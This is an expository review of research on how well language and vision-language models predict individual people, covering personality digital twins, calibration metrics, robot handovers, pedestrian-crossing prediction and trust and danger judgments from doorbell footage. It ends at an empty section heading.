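An average error across all users can't show how well a model predicts people at either extreme. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports errors separately for people with low, middling and high personality scores. The researchers gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 users and had each model answer a 60-question personality test as if it were each user in turn. The test rates five traits, such as Openness and Extraversion, from 1 to 5.

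GPT-4's predictions of Openness were off by 0.50 on average when it answered one question at a time. Scores drawn at random from the general population's distribution were off by 0.68, so the posts appeared to improve its predictions. But GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest scores, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest scores, for whom a random draw would have been more accurate.

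The makeup of the sample probably explains the lopsided result. The median Openness score was 4.25, so a model that predicts a high score for everyone will be accurate for most users but not for the few with low scores. Two much smaller models, Gemma and Llama 3.1, had an average error of 0.47 with no posts as input. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about the individual.

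The researchers then gave the models each user's true trait scores and asked them to answer accordingly. GPT-4 did this well for Extraversion and Neuroticism, even at the extremes. The three smaller models often did little better than the population-based guesses at one end of the scale or the other. A model can therefore fail to predict an unusual person even when it has that person's true trait scores. All four models are old, and Di Cursi and colleagues note that newer ones may do better.

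Zhang and Ma tested more recent models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, and found the same pattern. In all 17 decision tasks, the models' answers tended to be too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones. This doesn't by itself prove that the models are faulty, because the best possible forecast from incomplete information has the same tendency, as the walking-speed example shows. The more useful finding is that the tendency weakened when the models received information relevant to the question.

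The relevance of information about a person seems to matter more than its quantity. In Zhang and Ma's personality tests, a selection of closely related answers worked nearly as well as everything known about the person. In the Columbia study, a summary one-tenth the length of the full record worked about as well as the record itself. Di Cursi and colleagues found that adding Facebook posts sometimes improved predictions, sometimes made no difference and sometimes made them worse. For the pedestrian with the walking frame, one measurement of their speed would improve the car's prediction more than a long biography would.

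### Why some results look much better

Other research on simulated individuals has been more encouraging. One project simulated 1,052 people using two-hour interviews, and *Large Language Models as Simulative Agents for Neurodivergent Adult Psychometric Profiles* (2026) calls the simulations' accuracy remarkable. Peng and colleagues report that those simulations scored 85% on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. An earlier test of the kind of twins the Columbia group used reported 88%.

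These percentages are relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. In the second project, the twins' raw accuracy was 72%. People's first answers predicted their later ones with about 82% accuracy, and 72% is 88% of that. The correction is reasonable because a model can't be expected to predict people better than their own earlier answers do. However, 88% is not the share of answers the model got right, and neither 72% nor 88% shows how much better the twins did than a model that knew nothing about the people.

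The correlations measure different things too. The interview project calculated a correlation for each person across many questions, while the Columbia study calculated one for each question across many people. Suppose nearly everyone gives "I want to be treated fairly" a 7, "I enjoy music" a 5 and "I enjoy traffic jams" a 1. A program that answers 7, 5 and 1 for everybody will correlate almost perfectly with each person's answers, yet it contains no information about how people differ. Zhang and Ma calculated both kinds on the same tasks. The correlations within each person were medium to large, while most of those across people were below 0.30.

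Some earlier tests may also have been too easy, because LLMs have read about famous psychology experiments and can reproduce a published result without predicting anyone's behavior. In the Columbia study, the twins showed a strong preference for the default option in a classic experiment but not in a new one designed to test the same effect.

The right measure depends on the decision. A household robot that predicts which of several drinks one person wants can use the fact that most people prefer coffee to vinegar. A triage system has to tell patients apart, so only the correlation across people matters.

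### Measuring calibration, overall and by group

Wrong predictions about atypical people would be less dangerous if the model's confidence dropped for them, because the system could then ask a human. The most common measure of calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

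ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n is the number of predictions, n_b is the number in bin b, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. An ECE of 0 means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin. Researchers calculate a group's ECE using only the predictions about its members.

The two can disagree completely. Suppose a system makes predictions about 900 typical and 100 atypical people, with 90% confidence every time.

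| People | Number | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 900 | 90% | 855 | 95% | 0.05 |
| Atypical | 100 | 90% | 45 | 45% | 0.45 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 90% | 0 |

The system looks perfectly calibrated overall because it is slightly underconfident about typical people and badly overconfident about atypical ones, and the two errors cancel out. Atypical people are a tenth of the total but account for 55 of the 100 mistakes. If the system refers cases to a human only when its confidence is below 85%, the human will see none of the atypical people's cases.

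LLMs tend to err in these directions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. If typical people are easy to predict and atypical people are hard, models will be underconfident about the former and overconfident about the latter, as in the table.

Checking one group at a time can still miss people who belong to several. A system might be well calibrated for deaf people and for older people but not for older deaf people. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) defines multicalibration as calibration within every listed group, even where groups overlap. This covers older deaf people if the designer lists that combination as a group. Coverage guarantees limit how often a system's stated range of answers misses the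 truth, but they can hide the same problem if they hold only on average over everyone.

Designers may not know which groups to check. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a method that looks for them automatically. For each past prediction, the method subtracts the model's confidence from the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It then learns which cases are similar and averages these differences over them. A strongly negative average means the model was overconfident on those cases. In an artificial dataset with three clusters, the usual calibration chart looked nearly perfect, but the method's estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true hidden errors. Across 12 LLMs and four sets of real test questions, uneven calibration was common but not universal.

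The method works by averaging over similar cases, so it is weakest for people who resemble few others. Ordinary checks of accuracy by group are also weak for these people, because studies include so few of them. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) notes that the median accessibility study at two leading conferences has 13 participants. With one prediction for each of 13 people, a measured accuracy of 45% has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points, so researchers could hardly distinguish a dangerous system from an acceptable one.

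A low ECE, even within a group, also doesn't mean that the confidence is useful. The triage formula, for example, ignored the patient but was better calibrated than every model. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) also uses AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

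### Whether fine-tuning can repair calibration

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task, can greatly improve calibration. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) used data from RTL.lu, a news site in Luxembourg where readers can like or dislike each other's comments. A model predicted a user's next reaction from their earlier ones. The researchers used the probabilities it assigned to "like" and "dislike" as its confidence.

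Without fine-tuning, Ministral 3 8B was right 53.6% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.20. It was almost as confident when wrong (72%) as when right (75%). Predicting from the share of a user's past reactions that were likes was more accurate, at 59.0%, and had a much lower ECE of 0.064. After training on about 57,000 reactions from 3,247 users, the model was right 75.8% of the time for 783 new users, and its ECE fell to 0.006. Using a larger model did not remove the need for this training, since the 8B model before fine-tuning was more accurate than the 3B version but worse calibrated.

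Luxembourgish has only about 400,000 native speakers, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning can work for a small language when the tuning data contain plenty of it. The experiment leaves open whether fine-tuning works for people missing from the data, because the researchers excluded the most active fifth of users and anyone with fewer than four reactions, then drew the test users from the same filtered pool. The ECE of 0.006 is also calculated over all test users together, so errors in opposite directions could cancel, as they do in the table above. Schwager and colleagues call reliable confidence on unfamiliar data a central open challenge.

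Other experiments suggest that tuning can harm people who are missing from the tuning data. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, trained three small models to follow instructions and then gave them the same exam questions in dozens of languages. The training data contained no Yoruba, and on the Yoruba questions the models' confidence rose while their accuracy stayed the same. With one set of training data, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, rose from 0.05 to 0.32, averaged over the 42 languages of one test.

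Label smoothing, a simple change to the training, prevented most of this. Training normally pushes the model to give the right answer a probability of 100%. With 10% smoothing and four options, the target is 92.5% for the right answer and 2.5% for each of the others, so training pushes the model less towards extreme probabilities. With smoothing, Gemma's ECE was 0.04 and its accuracy was almost the same. This required no extra data in the neglected languages.

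Huang and colleagues studied general instruction training, but training aimed specifically at confidence may carry over better. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), training GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence on general knowledge and mathematics questions also improved its calibration on medical and legal ones. *CALIBER* (2026) also reports gains on unfamiliar question sets, but notes that calibration there remains difficult. Both papers tested new question subjects, and neither tested whether better calibration for predictions about typical people carries over to atypical ones.

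### Evidence on languages, disability and dementia

The best direct evidence comes from comparing languages. Grimbly gave seven open models the same exam questions in English and 16 African languages. In English, the models' confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.82. In the African languages, the AUROC was 0.60 and accuracy was half as high. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that LLaMA3 was also less well calibrated outside English, with an expected calibration error of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in other languages.

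Grimbly also found that a model could answer 7.6% of questions in an African language, starting with those it was most confident about, without making errors more often than it did in English. Correcting the confidence scores separately for each language cut the expected calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share of questions the models could answer within that error limit stayed at about 7.5%. This kind of correction lowers the scores without changing their order, so it can't move right answers ahead of wrong ones. If all the right answers had ranked ahead of the wrong ones, the models could have answered about half the questions.

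The same limit applies to the 100 atypical people in the earlier example. Lowering the system's confidence to 45% for all of them would make it perfectly calibrated for that group. But it still couldn't distinguish the 45 right predictions from the 55 wrong ones, so it would have to hand over all 100 cases or act on wrong predictions. It would also need a way to identify who belongs to the group.

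Part of the language gap may reflect difficulty. When Grimbly compared the African results with only the hardest English questions, the gap in AUROC nearly disappeared, because confidence was also a poor guide on those English questions. Most of the gap remained across languages for questions of equal difficulty in English, but the models still got more of them wrong in the African languages. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of poor confidence from that of harder questions. It also tested knowledge, not predictions about people who speak these languages.

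There is little data for testing predictions about disabled people. *PMMA* (2026) introduces a set of outdoor recordings of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, and reports finding no earlier public collection that covered all these aids and was suitable for detecting and tracking people. *Passable for Whom?* collected 8,883 judgments from 135 people with mobility aids about whether they could get past obstacles on a pavement. The same missing kerb ramp stops one wheelchair user and makes another take a short detour. A model that learns what "wheelchair users" can do would therefore still be wrong about many of them, because it would again predict something close to the average, this time the average for the group.

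LLMs may also get that group average wrong. The study of neurodivergent adults mentioned above cites research in which models portrayed identity groups the way outsiders describe them and understated the differences between members. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) reviews evidence that disabled people often get less useful and less accurate answers from LLMs. These findings concern how models describe and respond to disabled people, so they are only indirect evidence of how well models predict what a disabled person will do or need.

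Language models can answer many general questions about dementia. In *ADRD-Bench* (2026), one model answered more than 90% of questions about dementia care correctly. But on the questions that most models got wrong, their answers tended to overgeneralise or miss details that changed what a caregiver should do. Predicting how a particular patient will behave depends on such details.

*An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (Gangaraju, Wung and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to play a person with Alzheimer's disease who needs help with tasks such as taking medicine. Fourteen dementia-care experts rated 112 of its responses, mostly as fairly realistic, averaging about 3.5 to 4 out of 5. They also commented on 20 responses. Nine of these comments concerned mistakes about the task, such as a patient with moderate dementia planning several steps at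 the table without help. Five described the patient as too compliant, and five criticised the language, which was often too well formed. In these cases the simulated patient behaved too much like someone without dementia.

The experts judged how realistic the responses were, but nobody compared the responses with what real patients did. Such comparisons are hard because recordings of dementia care raise privacy and consent problems, and dangerous moments are rare. The researchers hope that simulated patients can eventually help train care robots. If the simulated patients are too cooperative, however, a robot trained on them will be least prepared for patients who resist care, for example by refusing pills.

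## Predicting what a person will do next

A kitchen robot may have to predict whether the cook will let it pass a knife, and a self-driving car may have to predict whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. Researchers can measure fairly precisely how well language models make these predictions, because within seconds they can see what the person did. The robot can observe this too, but often too late to use the information.

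### An early test on three datasets

In 2023, Zhang and Soh gave two LLMs questions that people had already answered: the version of GPT-3.5 that Azeem and colleagues also tested, and Flan-T5, a much smaller open model. Neither LLM had been trained on the tasks. The researchers compared both with models built specifically for each dataset.

The first dataset, MANNERS-DB, describes 800 household scenes, such as a robot about to vacuum a living room with six people in it. Fifteen people rated how appropriate each action was, from 1 to 5. Trust-Transfer contains 189 records of how much someone trusted a robot or a self-driving car with three tasks, before and after watching it attempt two others. SocialIQA has 1,954 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as why Tracy pressed against Austin in a small lift.

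| Dataset | Error of GPT-3.5 | Error of Flan-T5 | Error of purpose-built model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANNERS-DB | 0.737 | 0.739 | 0.764 |
| Trust-Transfer | 0.158 | 0.211 | 0.159 |
| SocialIQA | 0.278 | 0.181 | 0.340 |

Lower numbers are better, and each row has its own error measure, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. The LLMs matched or beat the purpose-built models everywhere except in Flan-T5's trust predictions. Flan-T5 did worse there because the prompt listed the person's first trust ratings in a way that looked like worked examples, which the model tended to copy. Rewording the prompt cut the error from 0.211 to 0.165.

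The averages hid a serious weakness in cleaning scenes. GPT-3.5 agreed with most raters in 96% of the scenes where the robot carried small objects, but in only 56% of the vacuuming scenes and 52% of the mopping scenes. In more than half of the scenes where it approved of mopping, most raters disagreed. The researchers reviewed the failures by hand and found 56 scenes in which the robot would clearly invade someone's personal space, for example by cleaning the spot where they stood. When they asked both models directly whether the robot's working area intruded on anyone's personal space, both answered incorrectly for all 56 scenes.

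When told to reason step by step, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer for 15 of 56 scenes. One wrong answer correctly included the distance to the closest person, 0.53 metres, and the working area, 2.00 metres, but ended with the conclusion that the robot would not intrude. The 56 scenes came from known failures, so the models' error rate on all scenes would be lower. But these failures are hard to excuse, because the prompt contained the necessary numbers and the question was directly about the problem.

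GPT-3.5 also understated how much people disagreed with each other about a robot's actions. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same tendency in more recent models, including GPT-5, whose ratings of an action clustered together while people's varied widely. A robot that uses such a model to predict people gets little warning that some of those in the room will object. *InterSocialBench* (2026) cites a wider comparison in which how closely LLMs matched people depended on the task.

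### How a misprediction dropped a knife

Zhang and Soh then built a planner that used GPT-3.5's predictions and tested it with 65 people. Each participant played someone washing up while a robot arm passed them dirty utensils. For safety, participants watched videos of the arm and made their choices in a survey.

At each turn the robot offered an object, and the participant either let the robot pass it or picked it up themselves. A good handover earned 1 point, a bad one lost 1, and picking the object up earned nothing. The robot could handle the spatula, whisk and scissors, but it would always drop the knife, which lost 10 points and ended the session. The participants didn't know this, so the robot had to make them wary of it before offering the knife.

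Under a basic plan that ignored trust, the robot handed the person a spatula, whisk, scissors and knife, in that order. Another plan used GPT-3.5 to predict whether the person would let the robot go ahead, and could have the robot fumble an object on purpose to lower their trust. If the person had accepted the spatula and the whisk, the robot offered the scissors by the wrong end.

The fumble usually worked. Of the 20 people who saw it, 18 picked up the knife themselves, compared with one of the 15 who had seen the robot hand over the scissors properly under the basic plan. Fumbling lowered the robot's score by 2 points, because it lost 1 instead of earning 1. Going by those choices, fumbling also cut the chance of a dropped knife from 93% to 10%, which is worth about 8 points. Overall, 28.1% of participants let the robot pass the knife under the GPT-3.5 plan, compared with 63.6% under the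 basic plan.

This comparison favors the LLM because the basic plan had no human model. A fixed rule to fumble the scissors every time might have done just as well. A simulated table-clearing task provides a better comparison. Over 10,000 runs, the best planner built on GPT-3.5 had the same average score as a planner with a purpose-built model of trust.

Under the GPT-3.5 plan, nine people let the robot pass the knife. For five of them, the sequence was as follows.

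1. The robot offered the spatula.
2. It offered the whisk, and the person picked it up themselves.
3. The human model treated this as a sign that the person distrusted the robot, and predicted that they would pick up the knife too.
4. On that prediction, offering the knife was safe, since the robot loses nothing when someone picks it up. The robot therefore skipped the fumble and offered the knife next.
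5. The person let the robot pass the knife, and it dropped it.

The five explained afterwards that the whisk's short handle looked difficult for the robot, whereas the knife's handle resembled the spatula's. Their distrust was specific to the whisk, so the human model was right about what they did but wrong about why. Two other participants saw the robot fumble the scissors and still trusted it with the knife, because they considered the scissors' shape unusual.

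A less confident prediction could have prevented some of these drops. If the model had put the chance that the person would let the robot pass the knife at 40%, offering it would have had an expected loss of 4 points. Fumbling the scissors first would have had an expected loss of about 3 points: 2 for the fumble and 1 for the remaining 10% chance of a drop. The planner would therefore have chosen the fumble, even without any information about handles.

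### Whether the model tracks what a person can see

People act based on what they have noticed, so a model that predicts them has to separate what they have noticed from the other information it has. *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tests this with 20 situations in which a robot queries an LLM about how a human observer would perceive its plan. In one, the robot must take a block to a location on its left or one on its right. It picks up the block and takes one step left. The LLM has to say whether the observer could tell which way the robot is going, and the correct answer is yes.

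On the original prompts, GPT-4's answers resembled those of 100 human participants, who were right about 70% of the time. The researchers then made three changes.

Adding information that should make no difference, such as a label on the robot calling it "Not a Legible Agent", lowered GPT-4's accuracy on all four kinds of question in the test.

The second added a sentence saying that the observer could not see the robot, and offered "Can't say" as a third answer. This answer was correct in every situation, because the observer could not judge a movement they couldn't see. GPT-4 got only 1 of the 20 right.

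For the third result, the researchers asked GPT-4 the same question ten times with its randomness set to the maximum, and its answers switched between yes and no. This is the weakest of the three results because that setting is meant to make answers vary.

The second result is the most relevant to robots. GPT-4 apparently judged the plan from the full description in its prompt, although the observer had seen none of it. A delivery robot with this fault might turn behind someone's back and predict that they know where it is heading and will step aside.

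Verma and colleagues repeated one situation on video with 20 new participants. When they blurred the robot, 75% of the participants correctly chose "Can't say" and the rest chose "No". They also gave frames from the same video to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. In three of four runs, it answered both that it could not see the robot clearly and that the robot's destination was clear.

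The researchers concluded that LLMs lack the ability to reason about other minds, but 20 situations and models from 2023 are weak evidence for such a broad claim. The prompt may also have confused GPT-4 by telling it to imagine being the observer and then describing everything the robot did. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that newer models trained to reason before answering were consistently more robust to altered prompts. They attribute the gain to the models finding the right answer more reliably, and doubt that the models have a fundamentally new way of reasoning about minds. For a robot's designer, reliability matters more than how the model reasons, provided it also holds in situations unlike the tests.

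### Predicting whether a pedestrian will cross

Predicting whether pedestrians will cross the road is a larger and more realistic test, because researchers have recorded thousands of crossings from moving cars. The usual tool is a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. In *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025) showed GPT-4V about half a second of video, as 16 frames with a red box around one pedestrian. The model had to predict whether that person would be crossing half a second later. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time.

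GPT-4V's accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. When asked only whether the pedestrian intended to cross, it was right 54% of the time. Telling it to look at posture and body orientation raised this to 62%. Adding the car's current speed raised it to 64%, and describing how that speed had changed over the past few moments raised it to 72%. The last improvement makes sense, since pedestrians often decide whether to cross by watching whether the car slows down.

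For each set of clips, the table compares the best vision-language model with the best purpose-built model. The last row comes from *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026), which used virtual-reality recordings from the pedestrian's point of view.

| Clips | Vision-language model | Purpose-built model |
|---|---|---|
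| JAAD, 126 test clips | 74% | 70% |
| PIE, 719 test clips | 81% | 91% |
| FU-PIP, 94 test clips | 74% | 73% |
| Virtual reality | 63% untrained, 79% after training | 73% |

The results reported by Azarmi and colleagues don't support their description of vision-language models as superior. On PIE, by far the largest of their three datasets, all seven purpose-built models did at least as well as GPT-4V. On FU-PIP, the difference is about one clip. Small specialised models also remain competitive. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) presents one that outperforms recent competing models on another dataset, and suggests using it alongside vision-language models.

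Li and colleagues tried several prompts in the virtual-reality test, so poor prompting is a less likely explanation for the models' low accuracy there. Each model watched two seconds of video and predicted whether the person would cross or wait during the next second. Without training on the task, the models were right 57% to 63% of the time, while always answering "wait" would have been right 57% of the time. Asking the best model to reason step by step lowered its accuracy to 57% to 59%. It also raised the time per answer from 0.3 seconds to 2.3 to 3.8 seconds, so the answer would arrive after the second it was supposed to predict.

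Training on recordings of other people raised accuracy to 79%, and adding the person's own movement and gaze direction raised it to about 83%. A car's external sensors would not provide exact gaze data, so the second gain applies mainly to devices such as smart glasses.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model handles rare behaviour. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) cites research finding that pedestrians signal explicitly to drivers in only 2.7% of crossings. A model that ignored every gesture could therefore score well, yet a raised hand meaning "stop" may be the most important thing in the scene. On eight short videos of an actor making traffic gestures, three small open models scored between 0.14 and 0.39 out of 1, and human experts scored 0.70. In an informal trial, ChatGPT-4o described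 a girl walking with her arms at her sides as waving or pointing.

### A car that brakes according to apparent age

*VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) connects a prediction of what a pedestrian will do to a car's brakes. The researchers ran the system in a driving simulator and also tested its predictions on 24 real clips. When the car is at a junction and within 15 metres of a pedestrian, one model writes a description of a single camera image. A second model receives that description, a log of how the car and the pedestrian have moved, and six example cases from Toronto. It then predicts whether the pedestrian will yield (let the car go first) and classifies them as a child, an adult or a senior.

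If the answer is "yielding", the car continues on the simulator's ordinary autopilot. If it is "non-yielding", the car brakes harder as it gets closer to the person. Hard braking begins 9.4 metres from an adult, 11.2 metres from a senior and 13.1 metres from a child. The researchers chose larger margins for children because they are less predictable, and for seniors because they tend to walk more slowly.

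In 112 simulated encounters, the system predicted yielding correctly 92.3% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a simple rule based on distance and speed. It was right in 10 of the 14 most ambiguous encounters. On the real clips, it was right for all eight adults, seven of eight seniors and six of eight children, but these groups are too small to show whether it is really less accurate for children.

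The age margins reduced near-misses (moments when the car was less than two seconds from a collision). Near-misses fell from 10 to 4 in 60 simulated encounters with children, and from 11 to 5 in 60 with seniors. However, the pedestrians all followed the simulator's default walking program, so the test shows that earlier braking helps, but not that the margins suit the way real children and older people move.

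**A child who behaves unusually.** The larger margin for children is meant to guard against unpredictable behaviour, but it applies only after the model predicts that the child won't yield. In simulation, the system wrongly predicted that 3 of the 40 children who crossed would yield, and it made the same mistake with 3 of 40 seniors. All six had been standing still and then set off within 0.3 seconds. The car queries the model only once per encounter, so a child who waits quietly at the kerb and then runs after a ball is predicted to yield and gets no extra margin. Applying the margin to every child near the road would avoid this, but the car would brake unnecessarily more often. Some planners instead widen their predictions when a person acts unexpectedly.

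About 80 million people worldwide need a wheelchair, according to *SAATT Nav* (2026), but the system has no category for them and its tests included no wheelchair users. A 40-year-old wheelchair user would presumably count as an adult and get the smallest margin. The first model might include the wheelchair in its description, but the braking program has no setting for it. Cues such as gait and leg position are also of little use for predicting what a seated person will do.

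The rules for driving on after a stop could be a bigger problem for anyone who crosses slowly. After stopping for an adult, the car may start again once it has stood still for two seconds with the person more than 5 metres away, even if they are still in its lane. The model then predicts again, and the person's safety depends on that second prediction unless the autopilot stops for them anyway. The simple rule is worse for slow people in another way, because it ignores anyone moving towards the car at less than 0.8 metres per second, which would include the pedestrian with the walking frame in the earlier example.

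Pu and colleagues don't report how often the age-group labels are wrong. If the car takes a short adult for a child, it brakes a little early, but if it takes a tall 12-year-old for an adult, it starts braking hard 3.7 metres later, which is almost half a second at 30 km/h.

Age is also only a proxy for speed and unpredictability, so even a correct label can produce the wrong margin. The car already records each pedestrian's speed 20 times a second, so it could base part of the margin on that. It could also use the child's margin for everyone, which would make the age label unnecessary. The drawback would be smaller than it seems, because the margins affect only people the system expects to cross.

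### Whether newer models have fixed the spatial errors

Nobody appears to have repeated the 56 personal-space scenes with a newer model, but indirect evidence suggests that spatial errors persist in small models. In the virtual-reality test, a model with 7 billion parameters produced a description in which a shuttle was moving and had already passed, when it had stopped in front of the pedestrian. In the braking system, the description of one child crossing the road included the phrase "calm pace", and the system reached the right answer only by using the motion log. Apart from ChatGPT-4o, the models in the gesture, virtual-reality and braking tests were small enough to run on local hardware, so their results are weak evidence about the largest models of late 2026.

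Training on the task and supplying measurements have improved predictions most clearly. Before the researchers added the six examples, the braking system was right in 83% of encounters with images alone, 84% with the motion log alone and 88% with both. Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-3.5 somewhat with personal space but hurt accuracy in the virtual-reality test.

The same language model could avoid the personal-space error if an ordinary program compared 0.53 metres with 2.00 metres and added a sentence to the prompt saying that the robot would clean where someone is standing. The LLM would then only have to predict how people would react. Zhang and Soh recommend this kind of division, with the LLM handling the task and a separate model handling shapes and movement. It works only for features that the designer thinks to measure, which in the knife experiment would have had to include the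 length of a whisk's handle.

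## Judging whether a person is trustworthy or dangerous

Research on trust and danger mostly compares models' judgments with human opinion or with what a video shows, because a security system that turns a visitor away gets no feedback on whether the decision was right.

### How a description becomes a judgement of trust

Psychologists often define trust as a willingness to depend on someone without being able to monitor or control them. They divide the reasons for trusting someone into competence (having the skills for the task), benevolence (wishing the other person well) and integrity (keeping to principles the other person accepts). A babysitter can be kind and honest but not know what to do when a child chokes.

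*A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) used this division to compare five models, including GPT-5, with 1,000 participants. Its descriptions of people implied high or low levels of each trait and varied the person's age, gender and religion. The model or participant then had to rate a senior manager, lend money to a business owner, donate to someone founding a nonprofit, choose how many days to travel with a guide, or choose how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The models made these decisions in 43,200 simulations.

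A simple formula describes many of the models' answers fairly well:

trust ≈ a + b₁ · competence + b₂ · benevolence + b₃ · integrity + effects of age, gender and religion

The b's are weights the researchers estimated from the answers. When GPT-5 chose how long to travel with the guide, competence had a weight of 9.2, benevolence 4.2 and integrity 4.6, and the formula explained 37% of the variation. For people deciding on donations, it explained 0.4%. The formula summarises the answers but does not show how a model arrives at them.

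In the manager decision, switching a trait from low to high moved the models' ratings by 3.2 to 3.6 points on average, and people's by 1.3 to 1.6. People also tended to merge the three traits into one impression, so a manager who seemed competent also seemed kind and honest, while the models kept the traits more separate.

Age, gender and religion made little difference to how the models rated managers, but they did affect decisions about money. Most models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman with the same description. Jewish applicants got between $2,000 and $14,000 more, depending on the model. People showed weaker and less regular effects, but the study could have missed small human biases because its 1,000 participants were spread over five decisions.

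The comparison of consistency is also a little unfair to people, because each model answered the same question many times, while each human answer came from a different person, and people disagree with one another. But a company that replaces its guards with a language model likewise replaces many different judges with copies of one.

### What a sharper, steadier judge does to security

If the manager results carry over to security, a single phrase in a description will shift a model's judgment about twice as much as a guard's. This helps when the phrase is true. But if a camera program writes "gave evasive answers" about a visitor who is hard of hearing, the model will overreact to a mistake that a guard might have given little weight.

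Such mistakes are common in machine-written records. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested video models on 27 public recordings from British police body cameras. The system that did best on most measures still reported unsupported events 13.6% of the time and attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker. A record could therefore attribute a bystander's threat to an officer, or an officer's threat to a bystander. The recordings over-represent serious incidents, so results may differ for routine footage.

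When the same model judges every visitor, its errors fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose a site has 20 entrances, and the guard at each one wrongly refuses 5% of honest visitors, more or less at random. Someone refused at one entrance will probably get in at the next, and the chance of two refusals in a row is 1 in 400. If one model with the same 5% error rate replaces all the guards, a visitor whose description triggers the error will be refused at all 20 entrances, and again the next day. An intruder who finds a story that works at one entrance can also use it at the others. The advantage is that the operator can find a consistent error by testing and correct it everywhere at once.

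A single trust score is also a problem in security, because competence can make a person more dangerous. A visitor's knowledge of locks is useful if they were hired as a locksmith, but it increases the risk of letting them in if they plan to steal. A system that treats skill as a reason for trust would be less cautious with the most capable intruders. Asking about each trait separately might avoid this, and the models' tendency to keep the traits apart would help, but Lerman and Dover tested ordinary cooperation, not threats.

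### Advising a call to the police when no crime is happening

Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested how three models judge danger in real footage. They used 928 clips from Amazon Ring doorbell cameras, each showing one person near a home. Human annotators labelled what the person did, and 39% of the clips showed a theft or break-in. They gave each model up to ten frames from each clip and asked separately, "Is there a crime happening?" and "Should the police be called?" They asked each question three times per clip.

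| Share of answers | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said a crime was happening, all clips | 0.5% | 0% | 12% |
| Advised calling the police, crime in clip | 39% | 58% | 47% |
| Advised calling the police, no crime in clip | 12% | 39% | 43% |

Gemini never answered "yes" when asked whether a crime was happening, but it recommended calling the police 1,284 times. The totals also imply that at least 900 of Claude's 1,237 recommendations to call the police, and at least 99 of GPT-4's 109, came without a "yes" to the crime question. In these cases, the model answered "no", hedged or refused to answer. GPT-4 refused to answer the police question 81% of the time, and the table omits those refusals.

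Answering "no" to whether a crime is happening and "yes" to whether to call the police can be consistent. A resident might sensibly call about someone testing door handles before any crime is certain. But this advice should depend heavily on what the person is doing, and the models' advice often didn't. Claude advised calling the police in 46% of its answers about people waiting at a front door and 42% of those about people breaking into vehicles. Gemini did so in 65% of its answers about people who came to the door and left at once and 57% of those about home break-ins.

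With activity and other factors held constant, night-time raised the chance of a recommendation by 33 to 48 percentage points, but all the recorded factors together explained only 10% to 37% of the variation in the models' advice.

The effect of neighbourhood depended on the comparison, and Gemini could look biased against either mostly white areas or other areas. With the other factors held constant, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to advise calling the police in areas with more white residents. The estimated difference between an area with no white residents and an entirely white one was 31 points for GPT-4 and 16 for Gemini. The prompts didn't mention the location, so the models must have reacted to something in the pictures. In a direct comparison of clips with no crime, however, all three models had similar false alarm rates in mostly white and other areas. When there was a crime,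 Gemini advised calling the police 65% of the time in mostly white areas and 52% of the time in other areas.

The researchers found no sign that darker skin made the models more likely to recommend calling the police. They suspect that developers have concentrated on skin-tone bias and left less familiar biases in place. All three models date from 2023 or early 2024. Residents had chosen to post these clips online, so crimes were far more common in them than in ordinary doorbell footage.

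### Newer models asked to spot a threat

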